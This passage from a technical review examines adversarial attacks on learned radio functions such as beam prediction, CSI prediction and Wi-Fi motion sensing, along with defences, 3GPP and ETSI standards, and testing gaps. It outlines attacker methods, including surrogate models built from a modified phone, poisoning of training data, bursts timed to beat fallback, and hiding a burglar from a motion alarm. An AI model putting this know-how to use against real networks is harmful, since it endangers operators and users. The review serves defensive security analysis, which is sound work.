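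Chiejina and colleagues used *distillation* to defend their Open RAN interference detector. A classifier turns each score z into a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Scores of 4 and 0 give 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 20. The engineer trains a "teacher" network at a high temperature, then trains a "student" of the same design mainly to reproduce the teacher's softer probabilities. The engineer hopes the student's output will change less abruptly when somebody alters its input.

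At ε = 0.1, distillation raised accuracy from 0% to 96% for the detector that reads spectrograms, and from 3.7% to 98.3% for the one that reads performance measurements. On the working network, data rates under attack returned to nearly what they were without the malicious xApp. The distilled model is the same size as the original, so it adds no delay. Smoothing would be harder to fit into the control loop, which allows one second. The spectrogram model takes 44 ms per decision, so a hundred decisions in a row would take 4.4 seconds.

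Adversarial training helped the spectrogram detector very little in the same experiment. But the comparison favours distillation, because Chiejina and colleagues did the adversarial training only with perturbations of ε = 0.02, a fifth of the largest size they tested.

Chiejina and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks on the distilled models. Even if they did, a gradient attack can fail because the model's gradients are nearly zero, as Saini and colleagues found with a 5G decoder, while damaging perturbations still exist. They left stronger attacks, such as the Carlini & Wagner method, to later work. Gajjar and colleagues later succeeded against this defence, so the 96% applies only to particular attacks up to a particular size.

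### Denoising

A denoiser is meant to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the model. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* places an autoencoder in front of the network that divides power among users. The autoencoder is trained to turn perturbed user positions back into the true ones and to leave true positions unchanged. The existing network needs no retraining, and the added computation does not grow with that network's size. The paper reports that the autoencoder outperforms earlier defences, works against large perturbations, and keeps allocations accurate when there is no attack.

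The attackers in these tests know the power-allocation network or a surrogate of it, but not the denoiser. The paper acknowledges that such filters have failed in image recognition, but argues that a radio attacker will rarely know every processing step in a base station. This may be true of an outsider, but an attacker who edits the stored positions from inside the network may be able to find out what software processes them.

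The input is also unusually hard to clean. A damaged photograph often looks unnatural, but a reported position shifted by 28 cm looks as plausible as the true one. The denoiser therefore probably has to learn how a known attack shifts positions, and it could miss an attack that shifts them differently.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation*, defend a receiver with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns what clean data look like by training to remove noise. The receiver adjusts each input to make it more probable under the diffusion model, then combines several predictions to make a decision. It doesn't need examples of the attack in advance. They report a bit error rate about ten times lower than with other methods, over a range of attacks. The benefit depends on the starting error rate, since a reduction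 from 10% to 1% would still leave the receiver many errors to correct. Diffusion models also usually need many passes through a network for each input, which is a serious drawback in a receiver that must decode packets as they arrive.

### Detection

A detector rejects inputs that show signs of a perturbation. It can be a separate neural network, or a simple check of the received power or the spread of the received points. This defence assumes that attacked signals differ measurably from natural ones, but the Magmaw attack was nearly invisible to a trained detector, which shows that an attacker can train perturbations to make the difference hard to detect.

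False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A Wi-Fi sensor that checks a CSI estimate every 20 ms makes 4.32 million checks a day. If it wrongly rejects one clean estimate in a thousand, it raises 4,320 false alarms a day. Requiring several suspicious estimates in a row would reduce this number, but interference from a neighbour's network can last for many packets and still cause false alarms. Rejection may also suit an attacker who wants to disable a motion alarm, because a sensor that discards its data is as useful to them as one that reports an empty room.

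A system needs a fallback for inputs that its detector rejects. The system in the fake-speech study runs a slower purifier only when its detector flags an input, which saves computation on clean inputs. A radio could likewise use a detector to trigger a slower conventional method.

### Conventional algorithms and second sensors

The conventional way to allocate power is to solve the optimisation problem directly. This method uses measured channel statistics instead of map coordinates, so false positions don't affect it, and it has no neural network whose gradient an attacker could use. But it is slower, and *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* notes that a neural network can cut the running time by up to 99.9%.

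The base station could add up the network's proposed powers, which takes almost no time, and run the full solver only if the total exceeds the limit. An attacker could then slow the base station by making this check fail constantly, but could no longer force an infeasible allocation. A perturbation that produces a feasible but unfair allocation would still pass.

FIRE's fallback is the phone's own report of its downlink channel. A base station could request occasional reports to check FIRE's predictions, and return to regular reporting if the predictions don't match the reports. Checking more often would reduce the traffic saved.

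For sensing, a second source of information can replace the conventional algorithm. When Yang and colleagues attacked only one of the three antenna channels in their identity system at ε = 0.3, the undefended model was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they attacked all three. They conclude that a system with several views of a scene is more robust to a local attack.

Extra antennas on the same receiver offer little of this protection against a radio transmitter, because its signal reaches all of them. A second access point in another part of the room is better, because the attacker's channel to it is different. But if the attacker controls the sender and alters its preamble, every Wi-Fi receiver gets the same false factors, while an infrared motion sensor would be unaffected.

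How well a two-sensor alarm works depends on the rule for combining the sensors as well as on the hardware. If the alarm sounds when either sensor detects movement, an intruder must deceive both, but a false detection by either one also sets it off. Requiring both to detect movement reduces false alarms, but it lets an intruder prevent the alarm by deceiving only one.

### Attacking the defended system

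An adaptive attack is simple to run against adversarial training, because the defended model is still an ordinary network with a gradient. It is harder to run against a denoiser that uses random numbers or many repeated steps. The attacker can run the denoiser normally but treat its output as equal to its input when calculating the gradient. To handle randomness, the attacker repeats the whole process several times and averages the gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* tests its own defence this way and includes the detector's decision in every run.

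*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of image classifiers, shows why one failed attack is not enough evidence that a defence works. Its first attack on a diffusion-based denoiser used a simpler network as a stand-in and failed, probably because the stand-in could not reproduce the denoiser's variability. A second attack ran PGD for 100 steps on 64 images that the defended system had classified correctly, and accuracy fell to an average of 28.1% over the last 50 steps.

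The second attack took two days on two powerful graphics processors. An attacker who needs only one universal perturbation could accept that delay, because the perturbation can be computed in advance. But RAFA's computation was already too slow for a changing channel, so lengthening it is a real obstacle for a remote radio attacker, though it would only delay someone attacking a stored image.

The radio studies differ in how close they came to this test:

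| Defence | Attack recomputed against the defence? | Perturbation sent by radio? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Maroto and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training of FIRE, Liu and colleagues | Apparently, with RAFA's own search | Not stated, probably not |
| Adversarial training, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* | Yes | No |
| Smoothing, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* | Unclear whether the attack allowed for the random noise | No |
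| Consistency training, Yang and colleagues | Not clearly stated, and single-step gradients only | No |
| Distillation, Chiejina and colleagues | Not stated | No, a program changed stored data |
| Denoising, *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* | No, the attacker doesn't know the denoiser | No |
| Diffusion-based receiver, Wang and colleagues | The abstract mentions no such test | The abstract doesn't say |

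None of these studies clearly reports how a defence performed against a crafted signal sent and received by real radios. The defended FIRE comes closest, but Liu and colleagues report over-the-air results only for budgets up to 25%. They tested the defence at 30%, a budget that the paper elsewhere uses in simulations, so this test may have been simulated too.

One simulation suggests that a defence could help less over the air than in software. Maroto and colleagues repeated their tests with noise added after the perturbation, 20 dB below the signal, to imitate an attacker at a distance. At a PSR of −20 dB, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 25.1%, because the noise disrupted part of the attack. The defended network's accuracy hardly changed, from 32.5% to 32.8%. The benefit of the defence therefore fell from about 15 percentage points to 8, while it still lowered accuracy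 on clean signals by 25 points. The simulation did not include fading or clock offsets, which could weaken an attack further and so reduce the defence's benefit further.

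## Learned functions in commercial networks and the evidence from the field

A crafted signal can do harm outside the laboratory only if it reaches a neural network that a working radio relies on. Public documents show which learned functions the standards cover, but they contain much less information about which ones operators have switched on.

### What the standards cover

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, publishes the standards for mobile networks in numbered releases. In Release 18, it studied neural networks on the link between phone and base station, and in Release 19 it made some of them part of the standard. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* names three features: beam management, CSI prediction and positioning.

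A beam prediction model either estimates the strength of some beams from measurements of others or uses past measurements to predict which beam will be best next. 3GPP allows the model to run in either the base station or the phone. For CSI prediction, 3GPP supports only forecasts over time by a model in the phone. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, explain that these forecasts compensate for the delay between a CSI report and its use. Positioning models can run in the phone, the base station or a location server.

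This list does not include predicting the downlink channel from the uplink, as FIRE does at the base station, so RAFA's over-the-air result does not apply directly to any function in Release 19. An operator could still use a model like FIRE inside its own base stations without a standard for it.

Release 19 also leaves out CSI compression, in which a network in the phone shortens the CSI report and a network in the base station restores it. The two networks have to match but may come from different companies. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026) describes the work on pairing them as part of Release 20, which is unfinished. In April 2026, 3GPP (2026) put the standard-writing work of its security, media and management groups at 34% complete.

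Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G* (2026) reported in March that 3GPP would now accept only corrections to Release 19. Manufacturers therefore have a fixed design, but they aren't obliged to build it. For example, draft notes from a 3GPP meeting mark a feature for AI processing in phones as optional, and each phone reports to the network whether it supports the feature.

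### What is in service

Manufacturers don't need a standard for a neural network that runs entirely inside their own chip. Qualcomm announced in 2022 that its X70 phone modem used AI for channel feedback and beam selection. The announcement shows that learned functions reached commercial phones before Release 19, but it doesn't show what the model takes as input or how much the phone depends on it.

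Wi-Fi sensing has had a standard, IEEE 802.11bf, since 2025. It defines how devices set up channel measurements and exchange the results, but leaves the interpretation to the manufacturer. Companies sell Wi-Fi motion detection to households, but a product can detect motion by checking whether the CSI varies by more than a fixed amount, so these sales don't show how many homes rely on a neural network.

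*TR 104 051* (2025), a report on AI security from the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI, lists three learned network-control tasks that 3GPP has specified: saving energy, balancing load between cells and handing moving phones from one cell to the next. These tasks are closer to the cell-switching application that Gajjar and colleagues attacked than to the interference detectors in the Open RAN testbeds.

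Learned receivers are further from deployment. Shatov and colleagues judge that machine learning is now mainstream in physical-layer research, but that practical implementations are mostly at an early stage. In their 2026 survey of network security, Liu and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated joint source-channel coding in many prototypes but must still solve security problems before it can be adopted commercially.

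DeepSig, the company behind the RadioML datasets, sells a neural-network signal classifier called OmniSIG for spectrum monitoring and defence. Shatov and colleagues note that standards bodies have given much less attention to spectrum sensing than to radar-like sensing, and that work on a common IEEE framework appears to be on hold. Signal classification is the function that researchers have attacked most often, but it is also one of the hardest to trace in the field because military users rarely publish what their receivers contain.

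| Learned function | Standard | Public evidence of use found in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam prediction | 3GPP Release 19 | A manufacturer's own version, advertised in a phone modem |
| CSI prediction | 3GPP Release 19, phone only | A related feature, advertised in the same modem |
| Positioning in mobile networks | 3GPP Release 19 | None found |
| CSI compression | 3GPP Release 20, unfinished | None found |
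| Wi-Fi sensing | IEEE 802.11bf, measurements only | Motion detection on sale, type of model often undisclosed |
| Learned network control | 3GPP and Open RAN interfaces | Testbeds, one using data from a real network |
| Learned receivers | None in Release 19 | Prototypes |
| Signal classifiers | None in force found | Software on sale |

### Attacking beam prediction at the base station

To make a base station give someone's phone a poor beam, an attacker has to change the beam strengths the phone measures and reports. That means transmitting close enough to the phone to compete with the base station's signal.

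The phone rounds its measurements before they reach the model. In an ordinary 5G report, it gives the strongest beam's power to the nearest decibel and the others relative to it in steps of 2 dB. An attacker's signal 13 dB weaker than the beam it imitates raises the reading by an average of 0.2 dB, which changes the rounded value about one time in ten. Raising the reading by 2 dB takes 59% of the imitated beam's power. For a beam 10 dB weaker than the best one, this is 6% of the best beam's power, so an attacker can still disturb the readings of weak beams with little power. Making that weak beam look as strong as the best one takes 90% of the best beam's power, which amounts to spoofing the beam.

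The attacker also has to know which small disturbances mislead the model. The weights are in the operator's equipment, and 3GPP specifies that the base station doesn't send the phone its decisions about managing the model. But an attacker with a modified phone could send invented reports and record which beams the network assigns. With enough of these assignments, the attacker could train a surrogate model. This is better access than most remote radio attackers have, though the network may combine the model's output with other rules, and a phone that keeps sending impossible reports might be noticed.

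A modified phone could also try to poison later versions of the model through its training data. 3GPP describes how the base station can collect this data by asking phones to log beam measurements and send them later. One phone would contribute only a small part of the data for a busy cell, so the attacker would probably need many phones or a training process that gives unusual reports extra weight.

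Encryption and error checks don't prevent the radio attack, because they can confirm that a message arrived as the phone sent it but not that the phone measured a genuine beam. The other safeguards limit how long the harm lasts. The base station resends blocks that fail because of a poor beam, and a phone that loses its beam can search for another. The attack would probably slow one user's connection until the network corrects the beam choice.

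### Attacking CSI prediction in a phone

When the model runs on the phone, an attacker can buy the same phone. Extracting the weights from the modem chip would be difficult, but the attacker could put the phone in a shielded box, feed it simulated channels and record its predictions. A surrogate trained on those recordings should resemble the model in every phone with the same chip and software, until an update changes that model.

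Power is also less of an obstacle than in an attack on the base station, because the base station's signal is weak by the time it reaches the phone and a small transmitter nearby can match it. Timing is harder, because the phone estimates its channel from reference signals whose schedule the base station sends in encrypted messages. The attacker would have to work out the schedule by listening, then disturb several reference signals in a row, because the model predicts the channel's next state from its history.

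Movement makes CSI prediction much harder to attack. A phone gains most from prediction when its channel is changing quickly, usually because the phone is moving, and the attacker's channel to the phone then changes too. RAFA's 13-second computation would be far too slow for a phone in a car. The attacker would need a perturbation that works without knowing the channel, or a way to update the perturbation within milliseconds. A stationary phone is easier to attack but has little need for prediction.

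A successful attack would make the base station aim its signal badly or choose too fast a modulation. The phone would report the failed blocks, and the base station would resend them and lower the speed. The attacker could keep the connection slow, but stopping it would require disturbing the data too, and ordinary jamming does that more simply.

### Monitoring and fallback

Release 19 also lets the network detect a failing model and stop using it. The base station calculates the performance figures for its own models. A phone running a model sends the base station either measurements or performance figures it has calculated, and the base station decides how to respond. The network can switch models or fall back to the conventional method.

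If a network falls back to the conventional method whenever the learned function does worse, it should lose little more than the learned function's benefit during a lasting attack. The loss could be larger if the crafted signal also disturbs the measurements that the conventional method needs. To avoid triggering the fallback, an attacker has to keep the damage below a threshold that the operator doesn't publish.

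Attackers can also target monitoring. Kumar points out that false measurements could lead the network to issue a genuine but wrong command, such as one to drop a good model or keep a bad one. Beam prediction in the base station is vulnerable because the phone's measurements can supply both the model's input and the data used to check the model. Acknowledgements and data rates are a better check because an attacker can't easily make a poor connection deliver data on time.

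The speed of the response also matters. Kumar simulated a network that switches to a new control model just as conditions change, and measured the total shortfall in service. The test used 150 separately trained models and delayed only the corrective commands. When the network kept the new model, the shortfall averaged 47.0. Returning to the old model when performance crossed a threshold reduced this to 20.5, but a delay of five control steps raised it to 46.3. Gradually blending the two models did better, with a shortfall of 7.6 without delay and 35.0 with a five-step delay.

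The simulation shows that a fallback can lose nearly all its value by arriving late. It doesn't show how fast a real network must respond, because its steps have no fixed length in milliseconds and it involved no attacker. Kumar found no time limit for switching or fallback in the 3GPP work items he reviewed. An attacker might exploit a slow response by transmitting in short bursts and stopping before the network reacts. If this happened often, the operator might leave the learned function off, and the attacker would remove its benefit without transmitting continuously.

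### Reports of attacks

A search of public sources in October 2026 found no reported crafted-signal attack on a learned radio function in service, and no independent test of such an attack on an operating network. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Few of these functions are known to be in service, and the effects of an attack might be mistaken for interference from a nearby transmitter or a signal blocked by a passing lorry. To identify an attack, an operator would need a recording of the signal received at the moment of failure and a reason to examine it. Armed forces would also have reasons to keep successful and failed attacks secret.

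Some descriptions of RAFA, the best-known laboratory attack, have made it sound closer to field use than it was. Adams (2023), in the university news article *CS Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities in AI-powered Wireless Networks*, says that it can increase location errors "by several meters". The RAFA paper reported a median increase of 0.71 m, in a simulation. In the same article, Deepak Vasisht, one of the professors who led the work, said more cautiously that the goal was to show that "there is more work to be done before we put these things out there".

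### Why an attacker might prefer jamming

Jamming and spoofing, by contrast, already disrupt services. In April 2024, Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference with satellite navigation had forced two aircraft to turn back. Neither jamming nor spoofing needs a neural network at the receiver, a surrogate model or an estimate of the attacker's channel.

Crafted signals can save power, but their advantage over noise in Flowers and colleagues' digital test was a modest 8 dB. A jammer using noise could make up the difference with an amplifier six times as powerful or, in open space, by moving 2.5 times closer, for example from 100 m to 40 m. For most attackers, either would be easier than acquiring a model of the target. The saving would matter much more if a real attack achieved the 33 dB of the simple linear model, because a jammer using noise would then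 have to move 45 times closer to match it.

The better argument for crafted signals is that the victim may keep trusting the system. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang et al., 2025) treats jamming, forged signals and adversarial perturbations as separate threats to radio sensing. A burglar who jams a Wi-Fi motion alarm stops its packets, and a well-designed alarm can report that as a fault. A crafted signal could let the packets through but make the model keep reporting an empty room.

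But the attack would have to keep working for the whole burglary. If the model makes one decision per second and the attack hides the burglar 95% of the time, the chance of staying hidden for a full minute is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, assuming independent errors. The burglar's chances would be better if the alarm waited for several detections in a row or if the errors came in groups. Even so, a success rate that looks high in a paper may be too low for a burglary. The burglar would also have to test the attack on the right model in a similar room, whereas many cheap alarms can simply be jammed because they ignore lost packets.

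Jamming therefore seems the better choice for an attacker who wants to stop a service, including the two cellular functions above. A crafted signal makes more sense when the attacker benefits from the system accepting a wrong output, as with an alarm, a positioning system or an interceptor's classifier.

### Requirements for testing

The most direct requirement comes from ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard for the security of AI systems in general. It requires developers and operators to design and implement their systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and to analyse the threats to those systems. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to. The provision on adversarial attacks doesn't specify a perturbation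 size, so two manufacturers could both claim to meet it after testing at very different power levels.

ETSI's telecoms report, which is advisory, warns that small perturbations can make an anomaly detector accept abnormal signals as normal. It suggests that operators may need a separate test bed for each new model because their networks are critical infrastructure. The report mainly examines uses in monitoring, network management and customer service, and does not cover beam prediction, CSI prediction or learned receivers. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) catalogues general test methods, including universal perturbations and attacks that require no knowledge of the model. An engineer could apply these methods to a radio model's input, but would have to add the channel, clock offsets and a limit on transmitted power to the tests.

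The terminology report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also covers all kinds of AI and prescribes no test for radios. The Open RAN rules on certificates and permissions address malicious xApps, but an authorised xApp can still receive a measurement that an outside transmitter has altered.

3GPP's tests concentrate on performance and natural changes. Gao and colleagues describe four cases: training and testing on the same dataset, testing on a different one, retraining briefly on the new data, and training on a mixture. The measures they list include accuracy, throughput, and the amount of signalling and computation, but not resistance to a deliberate perturbation. For positioning, the main measure is the horizontal error that 90% of estimates stay within. An attack that caused very large errors in 5% of estimates might hardly change this measure.

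3GPP also provides no standard dataset and recommends no baseline model. Without a common model to study, attackers have a harder task, but so do testers who want to compare products. Gao and colleagues found that a CSI model trained on one channel simulator could fail on another, and that retraining recovered most of the lost performance. A manufacturer's good results on its own data may therefore not hold elsewhere, even without an attack.

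3GPP was still discussing the detailed tests for phones in early 2026. A proposal in its *TSG-RAN WG4 Meeting #117 R4-2522277* would test CSI prediction in two simulated channels, one with reflections spread over about 30 ns and the other over about 300 ns. The test equipment would compare the throughput from the phone's predictions with that from random choices. At the next meeting, in *TSG-RAN WG4 Meeting #118 R4-2602154*, Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon argued that tests of generalisation did not need non-static conditions. These were proposals from companies, not agreed requirements.

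Kumar notes that 5G's integrity protection does not cover the lowest protocol layers, and that 3GPP's radio group has asked its security group how to protect control information there in 6G. Such protection would stop an attacker from forging a command to switch models, but it would not stop a crafted signal, because the phone or base station would still measure that signal and accurately report what it measured.

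Han and colleagues call for security standards specific to radio sensing. Much of the equipment needed to test mobile phones against crafted signals already exists, because the proposed CSI tests use a simulated base station and channel. An engineer could add a second simulated transmitter with its own channel and clock, send a crafted signal and then noise of equal received power, and record the throughput and the time until the phone or network falls back.
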